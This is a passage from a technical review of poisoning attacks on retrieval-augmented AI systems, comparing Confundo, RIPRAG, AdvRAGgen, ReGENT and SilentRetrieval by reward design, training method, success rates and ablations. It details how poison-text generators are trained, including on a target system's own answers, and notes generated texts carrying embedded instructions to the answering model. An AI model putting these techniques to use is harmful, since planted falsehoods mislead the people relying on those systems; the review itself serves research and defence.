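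AuthChain, the earlier attack that reached 54%, uses texts that average 115 words. That is probably more than 140 tokens, so a typical one doesn't fit in a 128-token chunk and will always be split. A typical Confundo text will be split less than a third of the time. Length alone may therefore explain some of the 34-point gap. Hu and colleagues could have checked this by shortening AuthChain's texts or by reporting its success on the texts that weren't split.

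The target system also used one of the three embedding models from the training as its retriever, so the 88% figure does not measure how well the attack works against an unfamiliar retriever. However, an attacker who knew nothing about the target could easily have guessed this model, since it is public and popular. Hu and colleagues tested other retrievers separately and report that nearly all the planted texts were still retrieved.

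The result on controversial topics measures tone rather than opinion. If the question is whether the Larkfield museum should charge for entry, a reply about the harm of charging and one about the harm of free entry could both count as negative, though they take opposite sides. Confundo's generator was trained with a reward for negative tone, though the reward came from a different classifier than the one used in the evaluation. The two attacks it beat were designed to manipulate opinions, and they may have moved some replies towards the attacker's side without making them sound negative.

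A reply counted as a hallucination only if it omitted the correct answer and a detection model labelled it as hallucinated. This test was stricter than the training reward and should have excluded most replies that simply declined to answer. "Hallucination" is a slightly odd word for the result, because it normally means that a model has made something up, whereas a model that repeats a planted falsehood is following its source. Neither of the attacks used for comparison was designed to poison a document store, so Confundo's lead over them means little.

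Another group has reported much lower success rates for attacks of this type. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against what they call Confundo-style poisoning. When they ran the attack on a system with no defence, it succeeded on an average of 27.5% of questions across five question sets, from 8% on Natural Questions to 62% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. A second run with a different random seed averaged 22%.

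This was not a replication. The system passed ten passages to the answering model instead of three, so a single planted text appeared alongside up to nine genuine ones. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false claim, and getting an endorsement is harder than getting a string into the reply. The "Confundo-style" texts may also have come from a generator trained differently from the original.

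Even so, the attack's success in these tests depended heavily on the answering model. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o and 4% with DeepSeek-Chat. Hu and colleagues had found success rates between 86% and 92% for every answering model they tried. The 88% success rate is better read as a result for one kind of system than as the rate to expect elsewhere.

### Questions outside the training set

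The main results come from questions that the generator was trained on. That is a fair test for an attacker who chooses the targets in advance, but it doesn't show whether the generator learned a general skill or found good wording for those particular questions. On new questions from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the result fell from 83% to 74%, which suggests that most of the skill carried over.

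A generator trained only on Harry Potter questions did slightly better on the same new NewsQA questions, at 78%. This suggests that the generator learns ways of phrasing a claim that work across subjects, rather than anything specific to one collection. The four-point difference is too small to show that Harry Potter is the better training material. With 100 test questions, for example, the margin of error on a rate of 74% would be about nine points either way.

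This makes the attack easier, since an attacker could train a generator on one convenient set of questions and use it on another. But Harry Potter and NewsQA questions mostly ask for short facts, and the transfer figures cover only attacks that plant a false fact. They don't show whether a generator trained on such questions could write poisoned text for questions that need a long explanation or evidence from several documents.

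### A puzzling ablation

Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the generator with one part of the reward removed. The last column below is calculated from their figures by dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate, assuming the attack succeeds only when the system retrieves the planted text.

| Version | Retrieval rate | Success, Qwen3 / Llama3 | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
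| Complete | 100% | 88% / 88% | 88% / 88% |
| Without retrieval reward | 66% | 53% / 61% | 80% / 92% |
| Without answer reward | 5% | 9% / 6% | see below |
| Without fluency reward | 93% | 77% / 72% | 83% / 77% |
| Without "pipeline optimisation" | 91% | 62% / 59% | 68% / 65% |

In the second row, without the retrieval reward, a third of the texts were never retrieved, but the rest changed the answer about as often as before. The remaining 66% is plausible because a text has to mention the subject of the question to answer it. The supporting passages in *PoisonedRAG* were also often retrieved without the question attached.

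The third row is much harder to explain. The system retrieved this version's texts for 5% of questions, even though the generator was still rewarded for resembling the question and not for changing the answer. Its texts should have been retrieved nearly every time and had little effect, much like the copied questions that Zou and colleagues planted.

Even if the labels of the two rows were swapped by mistake, the results would be hard to explain. A generator with the full retrieval reward would then have reached only 66% retrieval, and its texts would have changed the answer in at least 80% of those cases, though it was never trained to change answers.

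Another possibility is that the training went wrong. The texts in this version had the lowest perplexity in the table, so the generator may have learned to produce bland, predictable prose that scored high on fluency but had little to do with the question. But copying the question would have scored high on retrieval and been reasonably fluent too, so it is unclear why the generator didn't learn to do this. Hu and colleagues don't discuss the figure and conclude only that every component is essential.

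The success rates in that row are higher than the retrieval rate, so some successes happened without the poison text. Even if all the retrieved texts had worked with Qwen3, they would account for only five of the nine percentage points. The system must have produced the attacker's answer by itself on about 4% of the remaining questions. The string test may explain this, since a short target answer such as a character's name can easily appear in a reply for other reasons.

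Hu and colleagues added the fluency reward to make the texts harder to detect, but removing it lowered success by 11 to 16 points. The answering model may give less weight to clumsy text, or a claim may be easier to extract from a normal sentence.

The last row fits the idea that chunking separates the words that match the question from the words that change the answer. Without "pipeline optimisation", retrieval fell by only nine points, but the retrieved texts changed the answer much less often. Hu and colleagues don't define "pipeline optimisation", which presumably includes the fragment rule and may include the rewording term.

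The loss seems too large for fragments alone to explain. If chunking cuts about 30% of the texts, and 88% of those would otherwise have succeeded, cutting could lower the success rate by at most about 27 points, even if every cut text failed. The observed losses were 26 and 29 points. Many cuts would fall near the edge of a text and do little damage, so the fragment rule is unlikely to explain the whole loss unless chunk boundaries fell inside the texts more often than random placement would imply.

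### What the training leaves out

During training, the stand-in answering model sees only the poison text, so the reward has the same weakness as Zou and colleagues' generation condition. It does not favour a text that works despite contrary evidence over one that works only when there is none.

The omission evidently did little harm in the main tests, where the planted text succeeded 88% of the time alongside up to two other passages. But Hu and colleagues do not report how often those passages contained the correct answer. If many were only about the same characters or events, the planted text may have been the only passage that answered the question. Dahal and Xiong's evaluation method makes this distinction by separating the influence of a single passage from the effect of the mix of evidence around it. Yu and colleagues found lower success rates with ten passages, which would be consistent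 with competition from genuine sources, although several other things differed too.

The training also leaves out the host document. The program splits a text and scores each piece alone, but in a real store each piece shares a chunk with the surrounding text on the page. A 40-token text fills less than a third of a 128-token chunk, so it may score high on similarity during training but rank much lower once it is inserted into a page on a different subject, such as tram lines.

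Confundo's retrieval term also doesn't account for rank, because the attacker doesn't have the other passages to compare a text against. *Joint-GCG* can stop optimizing for retrieval once a text is securely in the top-k, but Confundo's generator is still rewarded for making a text more similar to the question when this no longer helps. A text can also score well in training and still miss the top-k in a store with many close matches.

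An attacker could fill some of these gaps by collecting public pages on the same subject and adding them to the simulation, both as host documents and as competing passages. This would make each score slower to compute, and the generator might come to depend on the pages chosen. An attacker who can query the target could instead use its answers, which reflect the real chunks, competing passages and ranking.

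## How is a poison generator trained on the target system's own answers?

RIPRAG, a method from Lv and colleagues, trains a poison generator on the target system's answers, without the attacker seeing the system's components. In each round, the generator writes a text for a target question, the attacker plants the text and asks the question, and a program checks whether the system gave the target answer.

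That check gives only a yes or no. If the Larkfield system still answers 10:00, the attacker can't tell whether the retriever missed the planted text, the reranker dropped it, or the answering model relied on the museum's own site instead.

Lv and colleagues call RIPRAG the first use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) against RAG systems, but Song, Liu and colleagues had already used it in a different attack in *The Silent Saboteur*.

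### Success and similarity

The reward for a poison text is a weighted sum of two scores:

reward = λ × success + (1 − λ) × similarity.

Success is 1 if the system gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. When the attacker plants several texts for one question, they all get the same success score, because the system gives one answer. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The similarity score needs no contact with the target:

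similarity = min(cap, s(question, text), answer check).

Here s measures how closely the text matches the question, and the answer check is 1 if the text contains the target answer and 0 if it doesn't. Because the score takes the minimum, a text without the target answer scores 0, however well it matches the question. The cap is meant to stop the generator from continually raising its score by repeating the question's words. It made no difference in the experiments, because the answer check already limits the score to the same value.

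Lv and colleagues used the keyword formula BM25 for s, and BM25 scores often exceed 1. With the constants used earlier for Confundo, a text that contains each word of a ten-word question once would score about 3.3, before any weighting for rare words. Lv and colleagues don't mention rescaling these scores. If they didn't, a text would get full marks for containing the target answer and a few words from the question, and including more of the question's words would not raise its mark.

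Lv and colleagues include it to give the generator something to learn from while its texts still fail, as Confundo's retrieval and fluency terms do. Suppose one text in 100 succeeds at first. If the attacker tries 20 texts, each for a different question, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^20, or 82%. All 20 then score 0, so training cannot favour any of them over the others. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a study of GRPO training with pass-or-fail scores, at the worst point 85% of groups gave no training signal.

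The similarity score can rank texts even when they all fail. A text that mentions 13:00 and the museum's name gets a higher reward than one that digresses into the history of clocks, so the generator moves towards texts that at least make the right claim about the right subject.

### Comparing texts across questions

GRPO compares texts written for the same question. Lv and colleagues replace it with batch relative policy optimisation (BRPO), which compares each text with every text in the current batch, whichever question it was written for:

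advantage = (reward − batch mean) / batch standard deviation.

Suppose a batch contains two questions with two planted texts each, and the reward counts only whether the attack succeeds. Both texts about Sunday opening score 0, and both texts about who built the museum's largest clock score 1. GRPO compares each text only with the other text for the same question, so all four get an advantage of zero. If advantages are instead normalised over the whole batch, where the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, the Sunday texts get −1 and the clock texts get +1.

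Adding the similarity score changes the picture slightly. This table uses invented scores and λ = 0.5:

| Text | Success | Similarity | Reward | GRPO advantage | BRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +1.00 | −0.56 |
| Sunday opening, B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.30 |
| Largest clock, C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | +1.00 | +1.30 |
| Largest clock, D | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | −1.00 | +0.56 |

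GRPO now produces a signal, but only from similarity. It treats text A, which failed, the same as text C, which succeeded. This would happen at any stage of training because texts planted together for one question always share a success score.

Lv and colleagues instead say GRPO performs poorly because poison texts for the same question are so alike that their rewards barely differ. That may be true, but the shared success score would make GRPO fail even if the texts were completely different. With one planted text per question, the group has only one member, so its advantage is always zero.

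An attacker could still use GRPO by writing several texts for a question and planting each one alone, so that each earned its own success score, but this would take several rounds of planting a text and querying the system per question. BRPO is more practical because it can learn from a single round, though Lv and colleagues don't compare the two approaches for the same number of queries.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) had already proposed normalising over the batch when training language models in general, including with one output per question. BRPO also drops GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, so nothing in the training pulls the generator back towards its original way of writing.

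### A good text or an easy question?

In the table, text D gets a positive advantage and text A a negative one. BRPO cannot tell whether D is the better text or whether the store holds no other passage about the largest clock, in which case almost any text would have succeeded.

In *BASIS*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that it is better to compare each reward with the reward the generator can expect on that particular question than with the batch average. Suppose the generator's texts succeed 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one. A success then exceeds the expected reward by 0.1 on the easy question and by 0.9 on the hard one. BRPO compares both with the batch average, here 0.5, so each success counts as 0.5, which is too much credit for the easy one and too little for the hard one. In training on mathematics problems, their method of estimating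 expected rewards had 69% less error than the batch average in *REINFORCE++*.

This problem mostly adds noise rather than consistent bias, because nearly every text written for an easy question gets a boost, and these boosts largely cancel out over many rounds. Over a few rounds, however, the generator favours whichever texts it happened to write for easy questions. *REINFORCE++* relies on large batches, such as 1,024, to keep the estimates steady, but RIPRAG's batches were far smaller.

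In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that batch-wide normalisation worked poorly in a closely related task, training a model to rewrite questions and documents so that ordinary search would work better. The advantages depended more on the difficulty of the question than on the quality of the rewriting, so all versions of a text tended to get positive advantages together or negative ones together. GRPO also failed, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned negligible differences into large ones. They solved both problems by subtracting the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation. That would not help RIPRAG when it plants several texts together, because subtracting the group's average removes the success score they share.

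By contrast, *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalising within groups, within larger batches or not at all. But reasoning training usually scores each answer separately, so, unlike in RIPRAG, comparing answers to the same question does not remove the success signal.

RIPRAG's results show that batch-wide normalisation can work despite the objection. Lv and colleagues did not test how much better it would work with a separate estimate for each question, which they could have done by recording how often attacks on each question had succeeded in earlier rounds.

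### Results with one planted text

In the main tests, the answering model receives ten passages, at most one of them planted. In the plain system, the Contriever retriever finds candidates and a reranker chooses the final ten. The hybrid system merges rankings from two embedding models and also has a reranker. Lv and colleagues mention no separate keyword search, so "hybrid" here means a mixture of retrievers.

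*RIPRAG* compares its attack with *PoisonedRAG* and with a method it calls iterative feedback, in which a language model writes a poison text, then tries again with the result of the last attempt added to its prompt. This model gets the same kind of information as RIPRAG but is not trained on it. Each table cell gives the attack success rate in the plain system, then in the hybrid one. An attack succeeds if the system returns the target answer.

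| Questions | Answering model | PoisonedRAG | Iterative feedback | RIPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GLM4-9B | 35% / 29% | 37% / 36% | 72% / 94% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 32% / 32% | 50% / 46% | 89% / 76% |
| | InternLM2.5-7B | 46% / 39% | 56% / 54% | 89% / 62% |
| | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 26% / 23% | not tested | 38% / 52% |
| HotpotQA | GLM4-9B | 54% / 53% | 59% / 67% | 87% / 100% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 51% / 55% | 70% / 69% | 97% / 94% |
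| | InternLM2.5-7B | 60% / 59% | 75% / 73% | 93% / 86% |
| | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 43% / 39% | not tested | 56% / 55% |
| MS MARCO | GLM4-9B | 23% / 26% | 33% / 33% | 73% / 87% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 25% / 22% | 49% / 49% | 73% / 76% |
| | InternLM2.5-7B | 35% / 41% | 42% / 49% | 79% / 58% |
| | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 17% / 15% | not tested | 35% / 49% |

RIPRAG has the highest success rate in every row. Averaged over the three smaller models in the plain system, *PoisonedRAG* succeeds on 40% of questions, iterative feedback on 52% and RIPRAG on 84%. Reporting each failure to a language model and asking for another attempt therefore closes a little over a quarter of the gap between *PoisonedRAG* and RIPRAG. The averages in the hybrid system are similar. Lv and colleagues don't say how many attempts they allowed the iterative method, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap further.

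RIPRAG's headline improvement of up to 72 percentage points comes from a single test setting, GLM4-9B on Natural Questions with hybrid retrieval. It is measured against a version of *PoisonedRAG* tuned on a stand-in retriever. That tuned version usually did worse than plain *PoisonedRAG*. RIPRAG's lead over iterative feedback ranges from 8 to 58 points.

RIPRAG succeeded on 35% to 56% of questions against DeepSeek-v3.2, which was much harder to mislead than the three smaller models. Those models have seven to nine billion parameters, so the highest success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the larger models that many commercial systems use.

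Switching from plain to hybrid retrieval had no consistent effect. RIPRAG's success rate on Natural Questions rose by 22 points with GLM4-9B and fell by 27 with InternLM2.5-7B, while the success rates of the two untrained attacks barely changed. Variation between training runs may partly explain differences of this size. Lv and colleagues say they averaged each result over five runs and found it highly stable, but they don't give the spread or explain whether they trained five generators or tested one generator five times.

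Planting more texts sometimes made RIPRAG less effective. On Natural Questions with Qwen3-8B in the plain system, it succeeded on 89% of questions with one text and 72% with three, whereas *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate rose from 32% to 52%. Lv and colleagues suggest that batches with three texts per question covered fewer questions, which made the advantages noisier. The shared success score may also have contributed, since it gives a useless text full credit when another text planted with it changes the answer.

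The RIPRAG paper also varies the number of passages retrieved. *PoisonedRAG* became less effective as more genuine passages were retrieved alongside the planted one, while RIPRAG remained about as effective and even improved on MS MARCO. The paper attributes the improvement to broader context. A simpler explanation may be that retrieving more passages brings in planted texts that rank lower, since a text ranked twelfth reaches the answering model only if the system retrieves at least twelve passages.

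The *PoisonedRAG* figures also support the view that rerankers are less effective against a planted text that has not been split into chunks. Both of Lv and colleagues' systems had rerankers, and a single *PoisonedRAG* text still succeeded on 23–46% of Natural Questions. It succeeded only 12–17% of the time in Nie and colleagues' system, which had a reranker and also chunked documents, though the answering models differed too.

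### What the target's answers add

Lv and colleagues ran their ablation on the plain system, with Qwen3-8B answering and three planted texts per question. The last two rows show results for the untrained attacks in the same set-up.

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RIPRAG | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| With a reference-model penalty | 50% | 66% | 55% |
| GRPO instead of BRPO | 17% | 61% | 14% |
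| Without similarity reward | 9% | 24% | 6% |
| Without success reward | 48% | 76% | 20% |
| PoisonedRAG | 52% | 75% | 48% |
| Iterative feedback | 57% | 77% | 60% |

The version trained without the success reward never uses the target system's answers. It learns only to write texts that match the question's words and contain the attacker's target answer. Without the reward, the success rate falls only from 82% to 76% on HotpotQA, but from 78% to 20% on MS MARCO.

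HotpotQA leaves little room for feedback to improve the attack. *PoisonedRAG* already reaches 75% without training, and as in Zou and colleagues' tests, a text that supports the target answer tends to resemble the question anyway. MS MARCO questions are web searches, often short, and the store may hold many passages that share their few words. Matching those words is then less likely to get a text into the top ten, and the generator has to learn which texts this retriever ranks highly and this answering model follows. Lv and colleagues report no retrieval rates, so this explanation is only plausible. The success reward may have trained the generator to get its texts retrieved, to make them more convincing, or both.

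Training on similarity alone did no better than prompting. It roughly matched *PoisonedRAG* on two question sets and scored 28 points lower on MS MARCO. RIPRAG therefore outperforms the older attack only when its reward includes some measure of success.

Confundo gets such a measure from a stand-in answering model instead of the target. Lv and colleagues' ablation compares using the target's answers only with using no answers, so it doesn't show how much access to the real system helps. Testing that would require training one generator on the target and another on a stand-in system, then trying both on the target.

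The results without the similarity reward are harder to explain. Lv and colleagues attribute them to a lack of early successes, but a prompted model that has never seen the target system already succeeds on about half of these questions. If the untrained generator did nearly as well, its batches would contain plenty of successes to learn from. Yet training on success alone produced a generator far worse than *PoisonedRAG*. The untrained generator may have been much weaker than *PoisonedRAG*'s prompts, or training may have made it worse, since without the answer check it could gradually stop mentioning the target answer. The generator's success rate before training would show which happened, but Lv and colleagues don't report it.

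The GRPO result fits the problem of the shared success score. If each group consisted of the three texts planted together, as the published formula implies, the GRPO version learned from similarity alone, like the version that used BRPO without the success reward. The GRPO version did worse than that one by 6 to 31 points, so batch-wide normalisation seems to help even when the target's answers don't affect training.

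These results don't show how well the generator handles unfamiliar questions. Lv and colleagues say that it can write for new questions once trained, but they don't say whether they measured success on questions kept out of training. They also list dependence on the original set of questions as a limitation. Hu and colleagues directly tested how well Confundo handles unfamiliar questions.

### What the generator learned to write

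Confundo's reward includes a fluency score, but RIPRAG's doesn't. Many of the texts that Lv and colleagues publish would look strange to any reader.

The paper's appendix contains 50 such texts besides the one it discusses in detail. Twelve include explicit instructions for how the system must word its answer. Another twelve or so state that they are meant to produce a certain answer to a certain question, or discuss how to write such a text. Several repeat one claim until they break off mid-sentence. Most of the others restate the question and then give the false answer in reasonably normal, though not always coherent, prose. One gives the correct fact in the middle and the false answer at both ends. The text discussed in detail gives the writers' correct birth years, but its conclusion about who was born first contradicts them.

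Lv and colleagues interpret the instructions as evidence that the generator learned prompt injection, which means hiding commands to a language model in material it is only supposed to read. Some of the wording suggests a simpler origin, because several texts repeat what looks like the generator's own assignment, including the request for a short text of a given length. An untrained model might also do this occasionally, and training would not penalise it if the text still changed the answer. Comparing texts from before and after training would show whether the generator learned this habit or already had it.

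The missing reference-model penalty may be one reason RIPRAG's texts read unnaturally. Restoring it lowered success by 16 to 23 points, which suggests that some of RIPRAG's strength comes from writing in ways that the original model would not. Lv and colleagues don't report whether the penalty also made the texts more natural, so we don't know how much success RIPRAG would lose if its texts had to be readable. Adding a perplexity score like Confundo's might not make them readable, because a language model can very easily predict a sentence repeated ten times.

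The odd texts also make the success rates harder to interpret. A system might answer that the museum opens at 13:00 because it relied on a false statement in a passage, or because it followed an instruction in a passage to give that answer. Lv and colleagues count both as successes and don't report how often each occurred.

### The cost of asking

Training the generator took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and up to three hours when the target had a defence. The version of *PoisonedRAG* tuned on a stand-in retriever took about three hours. Lv and colleagues paid about $0.70 per "instance", a unit they don't define, to use DeepSeek-v3.2 as the answering model. They conclude that the attack is affordable.

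These figures leave out access to the target, the scarcest resource. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Lv and colleagues estimated that training takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting text and querying the target. In the version published in July 2026, they say only that it requires substantial interaction. Neither version reports an actual count.

In the laboratory, a new text enters the store at once. On a real system, the attacker may have to wait for the system to collect the page again and update its index. If training takes 1,000 planted texts in batches of 20, and the system updates its index once a day, the attacker would need 50 days.

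Texts left over from earlier rounds can also distort the reward. The success score is supposed to reflect only the current round's texts, but the attacker in RIPRAG's threat model can add texts and ask questions but cannot delete anything. If yesterday's text about Sunday opening is still in the store, it may produce the target answer today, and the generator may be rewarded for a new text that had no effect. The experiments presumably cleared the store between rounds. An attacker who controls the source page could replace the old text, but would still depend on the system to remove the old version from its index.

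RIPRAG's tests also don't vary how the target splits documents into chunks. Lv and colleagues plant each text as its own document and don't mention chunking. In principle, training on the target's answers could teach the generator to write texts that work at any chunk size, because texts that split badly would fail more often. But a success rate measured on undivided texts can't show whether this happens. They also don't test a trained generator on a different system, so it is unclear whether the attacker would have to retrain it after the owner changed the chunk size or the retriever.

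An attacker could avoid most of the waiting by training the generator against a private copy of the target. The attacker could query the copy thousands of times without anyone noticing, but would have to guess the target's retriever, document store and answering model, so the generator would again be learning from stand-ins for the target.

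## Do other training and search methods do as well?

Confundo and RIPRAG both train a generator on numerical scores. Four other attacks, from 2025 and 2026, either train a generator on comparisons between pairs of texts or use no generator and edit one text at a time. Their headline success rates range from 40% to 95%, but these rates measure different things.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts written for the same prompt, one labelled better and the other worse. Developers often use it to fit a model to people's preferences. An older approach first trains a separate reward model to predict which text people would prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, using the loss

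loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the better text and y⁻ the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to text y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability of the same text under a fixed reference copy, usually the model before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the model stays to the reference copy.

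Each logarithm inside the brackets measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one text. Both are zero at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. For example, if β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the better text and halves that of the worse one, the gap between the logarithms becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss falls more slowly as the gap widens, so pairs that the model already separates well have little influence. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it also falls if both texts become less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor.

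DPO ignores how much better the better text is. GRPO normally keeps some of that information, but it loses it with two texts per question, because the advantages are then always +1 and −1, however far apart the scores are.

### AdvRAGgen and the copying shortcut

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) uses DPO to train AdvRAGgen, a generator built to stress-test the paper's two defences. The generator receives a question and a document about something else, and has to paraphrase the document so that the retriever returns it for that question. It writes two paraphrases, and a program scores them to decide which is better. This is called online DPO because the pairs come from the generator during training rather than from a fixed collection.

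The program uses three scores. The first measures how close the paraphrase is in meaning to the original document, and is supposed to preserve the attacker's message. The second measures how similar the paraphrase is to the question, according to a retriever's embedding model. The third penalizes copying the question.

Pathmanathan and colleagues added the penalty because early versions of the generator simply copied the question into the document. This did well on both of the other scores, because the few extra words made the document more similar to the question but barely changed its meaning. *PoisonedRAG* already gets its documents retrieved this way, without any training.

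The penalty uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without gaps. For example, a text that copies the question "When does the Larkfield Clock Museum open on Sundays?" shares all nine words in order. The sentence "On Sundays, tram 7 stops at the Larkfield Clock Museum" contains six of them, but the longest shared sequence has only four. The generator can therefore still use most of the question's words if it arranges them differently.

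A program can calculate all three scores, so DPO has no real advantage here in not needing a trained reward model. Confundo and RIPRAG don't train one either. DPO also doesn't specify how to choose between two paraphrases when the scores disagree, for example when one is closer to the question and the other is closer to the original document. Pathmanathan and colleagues don't say how they weighed the scores against each other.

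AdvRAGgen was trained with the Contriever retriever, and its texts were then tested on three other retrievers. The table shows the share of questions for which each retriever returned at least one planted document. FiQA is a set of questions about finance.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: question copied in | Natural Questions: AdvRAGgen | FiQA: question copied in | FiQA: AdvRAGgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
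| Contriever | 78% | 91% | 85% | 94% |
| ANCE | 68% | 79% | 65% | 86% |
| Multilingual E5 | 73% | 81% | 45% | 95% |
| GTE Large | 63% | 70% | 58% | 83% |

AdvRAGgen did better than copying the question in all eight comparisons, by 7 to 50 points, although its training penalised copying. This is probably because a copied question sits among unrelated sentences that pull the document's vector away from the question's, whereas a paraphrase can work the subject of the question into the whole text. Pathmanathan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

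The rates may look high partly because the researchers chose three documents per question and needed the retriever to return only one. AdvRAGgen's lead over gradient search is less certain than its lead over copying. On Natural Questions, gradient search succeeded 87% of the time with Contriever but only 18% with Multilingual E5. The researchers had limited the search to save computing time, and in a smaller test with Multilingual E5, a longer search raised the success rate from 16% to 90%.

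None of these figures shows that an answer changed, because the experiment had no answering model and the planted documents were random ones that contained no false answer. The meaning score is a weak substitute for Zou and colleagues' generation condition. A paraphrase that changed 13:00 to 10:00 would probably keep almost the same vector while losing the only detail that mattered to the attacker. An attacker who wants to spread a false fact needs the document to be retrieved and the model to repeat the fact in its answer. Retrieval can be most of the goal in other attacks, such as the one Pathmanathan and colleagues describe, in which a seller wants a product to appear in unrelated searches.

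### ReGENT: changing a few words

Song and colleagues' attack, ReGENT, uses the system's answers. It starts with a document that the retriever doesn't return for the target question and replaces individual words with near-synonyms until the retriever returns it. ReGENT has no poison generator, because it trains a small network to choose the replacement words rather than a language model to write text.

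The attacker in Song and colleagues' work sees much more than the one in RIPRAG, though they call the setting "black-box". It can read the document store and see which passages the system retrieved, but not their order or scores. It uses these lists of passages to train a stand-in retriever. Training starts with the lists for 6,837 questions and continues with harder examples, which are documents that the stand-in ranks highly but the target doesn't retrieve. On factual questions, the harder examples raised the overlap between the two retrievers' top three passages from 27% to 59%.

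A program then picks a word whose removal would noticeably change the document's relevance, and the network chooses a replacement or leaves the word alone. The reward for step t is

reward = λ × [R(q, dₜ) − R(q, dₜ₋₁)] + gₜ − pₜ.

R is the stand-in retriever's relevance score for question q and document d, so the first term rewards a replacement that raises this score. The naturalness penalty, pₜ, applies only if the document's meaning has moved too far from the original. gₜ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much the system's answer draws on the document. To calculate it, the attacker assumes the document has been retrieved and uses the target's own answering model.

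Like Confundo's string test, the rating can reward an answer that discusses the document but disagrees with it. Song and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it because a document that influences part of an answer may later influence all of it, and because the stance classifier they tried instead worked poorly on new topics.

The training method is PPO, the older alternative to GRPO. It credits each replacement with its own reward and, at a discount, the rewards that follow. For example, with invented rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5 and a discount of 0.9 per step, the totals are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.50. The middle replacement lowered the score, but its total is positive because it gets credit for the larger gain that followed. GRPO can't credit replacements separately like this because it gives every token in a text the same advantage.

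Song and colleagues tested 100 factual questions from MS MARCO, searching a store of 8.8 million passages, and 100 controversial topics, searching about 2,000 documents. They planted one document per question, and the system retrieved three passages. An attack succeeded if it produced a wrong factual answer or changed the stance of the reply.

| Questions | Answering model | Retrieved | Success once retrieved | Overall success |
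|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama-3-8B | 65% | 69% | 45% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 67% | 44% |
| | GPT-4o | 64% | 63% | 40% |
| Controversial | Llama-3-8B | 79% | 59% | 47% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| | GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 43% |

The attack replaced only 3% to 5% of the words, but for the factual questions, the documents already contained the false claim. GPT-4o had written each one to support the target answer, and Song and colleagues kept a version that the retriever did not return. ReGENT's main contribution was to get that version retrieved.

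An ablation supports this reading. Removing the reward for influencing the answer lowered success only from 45% to 40% on factual questions and from 47% to 44% on controversial ones, and did not change the retrieval rate. Removing the harder examples for the stand-in retriever lowered success to 21% and 22%.

Planting a plain statement of the false answer, a much simpler attack, did nearly as well on factual questions. It succeeded 40% of the time, and with 100 questions, the five-point difference could easily be chance. ReGENT's documents are supposed to look more natural, and human raters gave them 4.5 out of 5 on factual questions, compared with 1.7 or less for two kinds of planted instruction. But the raters didn't see the plain false statements, which might also have looked natural, and the factual comparison covered only 17 cases.

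Small edits may even make an attack easier to spot. ReGENT's attacker can add documents but can't change existing ones, so on controversial topics the store ends up with both the original document and a nearly identical copy. An operator who checks for duplicates might find the copy however natural it looks, but Song and colleagues don't test this.

### SilentRetrieval: gradient search with a limit on perplexity

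The other two attacks train nothing. The one in *SilentRetrieval* takes a passage that already ranks first for the target question and uses gradients to replace several words at a time. The search maximises

sim(q, d) − λ × max(0, perplexity(d) − limit).

The penalty is zero until perplexity passes the limit, which is close to the level that only 5% of genuine passages exceed. Confundo's fluency score, by contrast, keeps rewarding lower perplexity even when a text already reads normally. After the search, an ordinary language model adds a sentence that contains the false answer and matches the passage's style. Separate checks make sure the sentence supports the answer, fits the subject and doesn't make the text too unpredictable.

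The attacker needs the retriever's parameters to calculate gradients, but not the answering model's. The main tests used a store of 361,000 passages for Natural Questions and one planted text per question. Llama-2-7B answered from five passages, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The comparison includes GASLITE, an earlier gradient search that also limits perplexity.

| Attack | In the top ten | Answer contains the target | Answer endorses the target | Perplexity |
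|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79% | 64% | 48% | 413 |
| GASLITE | 77% | 59% | 44% | 39 |
| Joint-GCG | 81% | 78% | 63% | 156 |
| SilentRetrieval | 85% | 69% | 58% | 32 |

SilentRetrieval's texts were the easiest to retrieve and the most fluent, but Joint-GCG changed more answers. For every attack in the table, the success rate was 11 to 16 points lower under the judge than under the string test. Genuine passages had an average perplexity of 28. Human raters found 15% of SilentRetrieval's texts suspicious, compared with 7% of genuine passages and 57% of PoisonedRAG's texts.

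The success rate also depends on access. Texts tuned on Contriever had a 58% success rate, which fell to an average of 39% on five other retrievers and to 42% in a sampled test with Contriever and a store of 21 million passages.

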